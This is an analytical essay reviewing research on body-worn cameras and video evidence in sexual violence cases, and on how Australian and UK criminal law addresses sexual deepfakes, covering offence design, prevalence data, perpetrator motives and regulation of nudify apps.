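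Pfitzner and colleagues conclude that cameras are "not a cure-all". They accept that filming may ease some of the problems the Royal Commission found, but they worry about victims' privacy and control over their own cases. With a filmed statement, for instance, prosecutors might be able to continue a case that the victim wants to drop. Pfitzner and colleagues therefore want training for police, judges, lawyers and potential jurors, who all have to interpret a victim's behaviour on film.

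This fits the later survey well. One participant said that cameras "are only as good as the officers wearing them". In the kitchen example, an officer who asked about strangulation and looked up earlier call-outs might have got the answer right without a camera, while better footage would not have helped much.

Neither team, however, shows that training reduces misidentification. Iliadis and colleagues also propose clear rules on when officers must start and stop recording, and public guidelines on how police edit and store footage and who can obtain it. These simpler measures would not teach officers to recognise trauma, but an auditor could check whether police followed them. The measures would also address participants' fear that officers might record selectively or edit the footage.

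### Video evidence and anti-rape devices

Amanda Glasbeek's chapter examines video evidence in sexual assault trials. Her talk *Ghostly affect and spectral photography* also questions the demand for visual proof. It concerns the absence of body-camera images in the case of Regis Korchinski-Paquet, who fell to her death from a Toronto balcony in 2020 while police were in her home. Glasbeek challenges the common call for more cameras after such cases and looks instead for forms of redress consistent with abolitionism, which seeks alternatives to policing and prisons.

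Other research gives reasons for caution about video in court. University of Colorado Boulder's *Video evidence and unseen truths* describes media scholar Sandra Ristovska's work on how camera type, camera perspective and playback speed can alter jurors' perceptions. A camera on an officer's chest films the victim's face but not the officer she is reacting to. *The digital witness* (2018), an article in *Feminist Theory*, warns that digital evidence in sexual violence cases can reinforce old stereotypes as well as challenge them.

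Showing the footage can do harm even when it helps the prosecution. Regehr, Birze and Regehr (2021) interviewed Canadian criminal justice professionals about video of violent crimes. They argue that survivors of sexual violence who lose control of their images can be traumatised again each time someone views the footage. This is a particular problem when the recording shows the assault itself, because the evidence may then also be an intimate image that the victim never agreed to.

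Studies of court records could show how judges use such material. *He posted/she posted* (2025) analysed 108 public court judgments to examine social media evidence in sexual assault cases. A similar study could count how often body-camera footage helped or damaged a victim's case, at least where the judge's reasons mentioned it.

Lesley McMillan and Deborah White write about devices that are supposed to prevent assault. In their earlier article, *Innovating the problem away*, they examined websites that promoted phone apps, wearable alarms, and devices worn on or inside the body, mainly to women. They considered the possible benefits but warned of unintended physical, social and legal consequences, which might harm the women who used the devices and weaken their legal cases. Websites are good evidence of what sellers promise, but not of how well the products work or how often they cause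 harm.

A defence lawyer could ask why a woman who owned an alarm did not press it, much as classmates could ask why the New Zealand schoolgirls had sent a picture. An alarm may also be of little use against a partner who knows where she keeps it. In *Technologising Rape and Sexual Assault*, McMillan and White cite an estimate that 35% of women worldwide have experienced physical or sexual violence by a partner, or sexual violence by someone else. They discuss the devices' appearance in the context of states' failure to reduce rape and sexual assault despite decades of legal reform and education.

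## Deepfake sexual abuse and the criminal law

Chapter 29 of the handbook, by Flynn, Clough and Cooke, is about deepfake abuse. A man who wanted to spread an intimate image of a woman once had to obtain one, usually because she had trusted him or he had secretly filmed her. With AI he needs only a picture of her face. According to the chapter's abstract, this has essentially removed the need for any relationship between abuser and victim, so many more people could become abusers or victims. Flynn, Clough and Cooke examine whether Australian criminal law is keeping pace, and recommend a mix of responses and more research.

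The chapter was right about how easy deepfakes had become to make, and Gotsis (2025) cites it on this point in *Sexually explicit deepfakes and the criminal law in NSW*. According to an industry report that Gotsis quotes, by 2023 anyone with one clear photograph of a face could make a 60-second pornographic video for free in under 25 minutes.

It is less clear how far the pool of victims has widened. The same industry report, by the company Security Hero, counted 95,820 deepfake videos online in 2023. About 98% were sexual, and of the people shown in those, 99% were women and 94% worked in entertainment. By that count, most victims were still public figures. But a count of online videos would miss images shared privately, such as a fake photograph that a man sends to his former partner's colleagues on WhatsApp.

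Some of the growth figures that reached Parliament are inconsistent. *Key Issues*, a chapter of an Australian Senate committee's 2024 report on deepfake legislation, quotes the eSafety Commissioner's statement that explicit deepfakes had increased by as much as 550% "year on year" since 2019. Security Hero's 550% figure is the total rise over four years. If it were the annual rise, there would have been only about 54 deepfake videos in 2019. The committee also repeated a claim that deepfakes double every six months, which would mean 256 times as many after four years, whereas a 550% rise means 6.5 times as many.

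There was little research on deepfake victims in 2021, so Flynn, Clough and Cooke relied on studies of people whose genuine images had been shared. They thought deepfake victims would suffer many of the same harms, including constant vigilance and damage to work and relationships. Noelle Martin, who wrote one of the handbook's opening chapters, told the Senate inquiry that the sharing of deepfake images of her was "life-destroying and shattering".

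### The parts of an offence

Legislators writing a deepfake offence have to decide which images it covers, what the accused must do with them, what the accused must know or intend, and who has to prove consent. Australia's federal law in 2021 covered too few images because it applied only to "private sexual material", meaning material from circumstances in which a reasonable person would expect privacy.

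Federal prosecutors told the Australian Parliament's inquiry that the law did not cover a man who put a woman's face on a publicly available pornographic video, because neither her face nor the video was private. It did apply if he started from a nude photograph she had sent him in confidence. Her protection therefore depended on his source material, although viewers might see much the same thing in either case.

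Australia's *Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Act 2024*, in force since 3 September 2024, removed the privacy test. It covers material that shows, or appears to show, an adult in a sexual pose or activity, or certain parts of the body. It applies whether or not someone has altered the material or made it entirely with technology. Separate child abuse laws apply if the person is, or appears to be, under 18.

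The new law punishes transmission by a "carriage service", such as the internet or a phone network. Transmission includes publishing and advertising. Making the image is not an offence by itself, but it raises the maximum sentence for transmitting it from six years to seven. The Act doesn't cover threats, although sexual extortion was the form of image-based abuse that people most often reported to the eSafety Commissioner. Prosecutors can use an older harassment offence if the threat came by phone or online.

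The accused must have known that the person did not consent, or have been reckless about whether they did, which includes giving no thought to consent. Prosecutors do not have to show that he meant to hurt anyone, which is sensible because many people who make deepfakes say they were joking.

Clough told the inquiry that, as he read the bill, prosecutors had to prove what the accused knew or disregarded about consent, but not that consent was absent. Read literally, the bill could make a man guilty of forwarding a picture without thinking about consent, even if the woman had been happy for him to send it. Flynn liked the rule on recklessness because it obliges people to think about consent first, but she also saw value in a clear definition of consent. The government left the word with its ordinary meaning of free and voluntary agreement.

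### One image, in 2021 and now

Suppose a man in Sydney finds a stranger's holiday photograph on her public profile. He uses an AI tool to put her face on a pornography actor's body, keeps the file for a month and then posts it on a public forum.

In 2021 no Australian state had an offence aimed at making such an image of an adult. Victoria introduced the first in 2022. The federal image offence probably didn't apply to the posting either, for the reason prosecutors later gave. New South Wales had prohibited the distribution of intimate images, including altered ones, since 2017, so state police could probably have charged him once he posted the image. Even that charge would have been doubtful if he had generated a completely new picture that looked like her.

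Today he commits an offence on the first day. New South Wales' *Crimes Amendment (Intimate Image and Audio Material) Act 2025* makes it a crime to alter an image in this way without consent, or to create an image of a "simulated person" whom an acquaintance would take for the real person. The *Commencement Proclamation* (2025) brought the law into force on 16 February 2026. When he posts the picture, he also commits the federal offence, which carries the higher maximum penalty because he made the picture.

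New South Wales kept an expectation of privacy in its definition. But the definition expressly includes images altered to appear to show private parts, so a court would probably judge that expectation by the scene in the fake rather than by the photograph the face came from.

If the same man lived in Adelaide, he might be safe from prosecution until he posted the image. South Australia's *Summary Offences (Humiliating, Degrading or Invasive Depictions) Amendment Act 2025* also makes creation an offence, but it excludes content that "consists of or incorporates" an image covered by the state's older law. In May 2025, a minister told the state's parliament that the older law made it unlawful to distribute edited images of real people. Someone who edits a real photograph and keeps the result may therefore break neither law.

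The South Australian Attorney-General's Department's *Nation leading changes tackling the dark side of artificial intelligence* (2025) presents the new offences, in force since 3 November 2025, as filling the gap for images generated entirely by AI or other digital technology. A "nudify" app takes a photograph and returns a naked version. A prosecutor could argue that the app generates a new image, but the defence would argue that the image is based on a photograph and so was not entirely generated.

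| Law | Making | Sharing | Threats | Consent | Maximum prison term, adult images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal (2024) | Only increases the penalty for sharing | Yes, online or by phone | No | Prosecution proves knowledge or recklessness | 6 years, or 7 if the sender made the image |
| New South Wales (2025) | Yes | Yes | To make or share | For making, prosecution proves lack of consent, and knowledge or recklessness | 3 years for making, or threatening to make |
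| South Australia (2025), wholly generated images | Yes | Yes | To share | Accused proves written consent | 2 years for making or sharing a sexual image, 1 for threats |

The first federal prosecution came from Adelaide. According to Mamamia's *'I was not yours to expose.'* (2026), William Yeates was 18 when he began offending in October 2024, about a month after the Act took effect. He altered photographs from a young woman's social media account, including one from her school graduation, and posted them on X and a pornographic site. She first saw her graduation picture on a pornographic website.

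The Queenslander's *‘Degrading’: deepfake porn offender spared time in jail* (2026) reports that a judge sentenced him on 27 October to two years and three months in prison but suspended the whole term. She took into account his guilty plea, youth, mental health and prospects of rehabilitation. The Law Council of Australia had worried that the federal maximums were out of line with state ones, which were around three years. This sentence would have been possible under the state maximums, though one guilty plea by a young first offender is limited evidence.

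The UK has moved in the same direction. Kim Barker and Olga Jurasz's handbook chapter on the law in England and Wales predates these changes. The Online Safety Act 2023 criminalised sharing a sexualised deepfake of an adult, or threatening to, but not making one. Newer legislation also covers making one. Durham University's *Reforming criminal laws on deepfakes and image based sexual abuse* describes how Clare McGlynn, a law professor there, helped draft a version based on consent. It also covers people who ask someone else to make the image, so a man can't avoid liability by ordering one from an anonymous stranger on a forum.

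### Who makes deepfakes, and why

Flynn wrote about the subject again in 2024 with Powell, Asia Eaton and Adrian Scott, in *Legal loopholes don't help victims of sexualised deepfakes abuse*, published in Monash Lens. They said the law was ambiguous about making or possessing a deepfake of an adult almost everywhere in Australia outside Victoria. They also announced an Australian Research Council study of the number of victims and perpetrators, the harms and the best responses in Australia, the UK and the United States.

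The best prevalence figures they had came from a 2019 survey of 6,109 people in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. About 14% said that someone had made, shared or threatened to share a digitally altered sexual image of them, and around 8% admitted doing this to someone else. These numbers are large, but they don't specifically measure deepfakes, because "digitally altered" includes ordinary photo editing and few people had access to good AI tools in 2019.

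SBS News' *AI fuelling online sexual harm for Australian teenagers, study finds* (2026) gives a newer estimate for children, reporting that at least one young person in every Year 12 classroom has experienced AI-facilitated sexual abuse or knows someone who has. One victim known across a school could account for every such answer there, so the estimate is a better guide to how many teenagers have come across the abuse than to how many have suffered it.

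The main evidence on motives comes from *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (2025), for which Flynn, Powell and colleagues interviewed 10 perpetrators and 15 victims across Australia in June 2024. A recruitment company found the participants in its database. Eight of the perpetrators were men, and 11 of the victims were women.

Some perpetrators said they were curious about what the software could do. One described "a little God like buzz" on finding they could make such a thing. Others wanted revenge. A man whose relationship with an employee had ended sent altered images of her to workplace WhatsApp groups, and to another group that included her adult daughter. Several did it to impress or amuse male friends, and one had the pictures printed on T-shirts. Four victims said someone they had met online threatened to release the images unless they paid.

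Only perpetrators mentioned curiosity as a motive, and only victims mentioned money. This is probably because professional extortionists are unlikely to agree to a university interview, and a victim can't easily tell that the man who made the picture was mostly interested in the software.

The interviews give some support to the handbook chapter's claim about relationships. Flynn and colleagues found more abuse by strangers and friends, and less by partners, than in the 2019 survey, but they say the small number of partner cases may result from how they recruited people. Although AI means a perpetrator no longer needs a relationship with the victim, in the accounts of deliberate harm the perpetrator was always a partner, a former partner or someone whose romantic interest the victim had not returned.

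All ten perpetrators had shared the images they made, and seven had also abused people with genuine images. A law against sharing could have applied to all of them, but none reported any legal penalty. Three victims tried to report the abuse to police, who took no action. One was advised to change her phone number, and another to delete the photo.

### Should making one be a crime?

Submitters to the Senate inquiry repeatedly asked for an offence of creating sexual deepfakes. McGlynn and Toparlak (2024) set out options for one in *Creating Sexually Explicit Deepfakes*, and told the senators to think of creating them as "the new voyeurism". A man who secretly films a woman in the shower commits a crime even if he shows nobody and she never finds out. In their view, a man who makes a realistic sexual video of a woman without her consent wrongs her in a similar way.

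The comparison with voyeurism is good but not perfect, because a voyeur sees something real that the victim had kept private, while a deepfake maker learns nothing about her body. If the wrong is simply using somebody for sexual gratification without consent, it is hard to explain why private fantasies should be legal. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, had recommended against an offence of merely making an intimate image without consent.

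A more practical argument that avoids this difficulty is that a file, unlike a fantasy, can leak or be used as a threat. Lawyers and support services told the Australian Parliament's inquiry that in some controlling relationships, an image is an implied threat as soon as the victim knows it exists. Making it an offence to create such images would let police step in before an image spreads, which matters because nobody can reliably get it back afterwards.

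South Australia's law supports the worry about scope. Its creation offence covers "humiliating or degrading" depictions, which need not be sexual and include any assault on a simulated person. A satirist who generates a realistic picture of a politician being punched would seem to commit an offence by making it, because the exception for artistic merit applies only to distribution. The consent defence requires written consent, so a couple who made such images together with only spoken consent would have no defence on the face of the Act. Police would probably not pursue either case, but the Law Council objected to the federal bill because broad drafting leaves too much to the discretion of police and prosecutors. The New South Wales offence is narrower, since it covers only intimate material and requires at least recklessness about consent.

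Proving the offence is harder. If the man in Sydney never posts his picture, the stranger will never know to complain. Police might find it only when they search his phone for another reason, and they would then have to prove that he made it and identify her. An offence of creation is therefore likely to add charges to other cases more often than it leads to cases of its own. The offence could still be worth having where a former partner has seen the file, or where a group of friends has passed around the software and one of them reports it.

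Australia's constitution also limits the federal government's power to criminalise making an image, as opposed to sending one, and officials told the inquiry that this was usually a matter for the states. Clough suggested that Parliament might rely on Australia's international obligations, or instead criminalise accessing such material online. Without a federal solution, the law will continue to differ between states such as New South Wales and South Australia.

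Many of those who break these laws may also be children. Federal criminal responsibility begins at 10, and the 2024 Act applies to a pupil who makes a deepfake of a teacher and sends it to classmates. Flynn argued that the Director of Public Prosecutions should have to approve charges against children, as in Victoria, and that education should come first. New South Wales requires such approval before anyone under 16 is charged with its new creation offence. The federal Act has no equivalent rule.

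Judging by the interviews, threats seem at least as urgent a gap in the law as creation. Of the 15 victims, eight had faced a threat to make an image and seven a threat to share one, about as many as had experienced the sharing itself. Flynn had told the senators that abusers make such threats whether or not an image exists. New South Wales now punishes a threat to make an image if the person making the threat intends the victim to fear it will be carried out. South Australia's new offence covers only threats to distribute.

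On balance, the case for criminalising the creation of deepfake sexual images is sound, provided the offence is as narrow as the one in New South Wales. The offence's most useful effect may be on companies. Flynn and her co-authors argued in Monash Lens that outlawing the creation of such images would make it harder to advertise apps designed to make them. That is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that it has this effect.

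### Regulators and companies

For someone whose image is already online, removal may matter more than a trial. The eSafety Commissioner can order websites and individuals to take down deepfakes, and can seek civil penalties of up to $165,000 from a person who posts an intimate image without consent or threatens to. In 2023–24 the office received 7,270 reports of intimate images, real and fake, and says it got the material removed in 98% of cases. The figure doesn't measure how often images reappeared, and Yeates's victim is still afraid that hers will.

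Civil action and prosecution can also follow one another. The Commissioner's first deepfake court case, in 2023, was against Antonio Rotondo of Brisbane. Information Age's *Deepfake creator jailed over sexualised images* (2026) reports that he has since gone to prison over fake nudes of women and girls. A civil penalty, however, has little effect on an offender who cannot pay it.

Alexa Dodge's handbook chapter covers restorative and civil responses, which could suit some of the cases in Flynn's interviews better than prosecution. One victim thought the man who made her image had meant it as "a very stupid joke". She might prefer an apology and proof that he had deleted it. The same process would be a poor idea for a woman whose former partner made the images to control her, since it could bring her back into contact with him.

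Gore and Du Preez write in the handbook about corporate responsibility, which Flynn's own proposals have increasingly addressed. She told the Senate inquiry that nudify apps should not be advertised on social media. One witness said that until recently an app store had rated some of them suitable for children aged four and above. Flynn and colleagues now want governments to work together to regulate the tools' availability and advertising, and the searches that lead to them. They also want pornography sites to screen for deepfakes. Monash University's *New report uncovers perpetrator and victim perspectives on sexualised deepfake abuse* (2025) adds that laws on consuming such images may help. Martin has called for penalties for companies that profit from the abuse.

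Doughty Street Chambers' *The legal response to AI generated sexual deepfakes* reports that Malaysia and Indonesia went further and blocked the AI chatbot Grok entirely, but notes that users can get around such a block with a VPN, which hides their location. Scarlet Alliance, which represents Australian sex workers, and the New South Wales Council for Civil Liberties warned that new duties on platforms must not push sex workers offline.

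Rules on app stores and search results won't stop someone who can run open-source software at home, but they might stop people who are less determined. One of the men Flynn's team interviewed said he "literally Googled it" when asked how he had found his tool.
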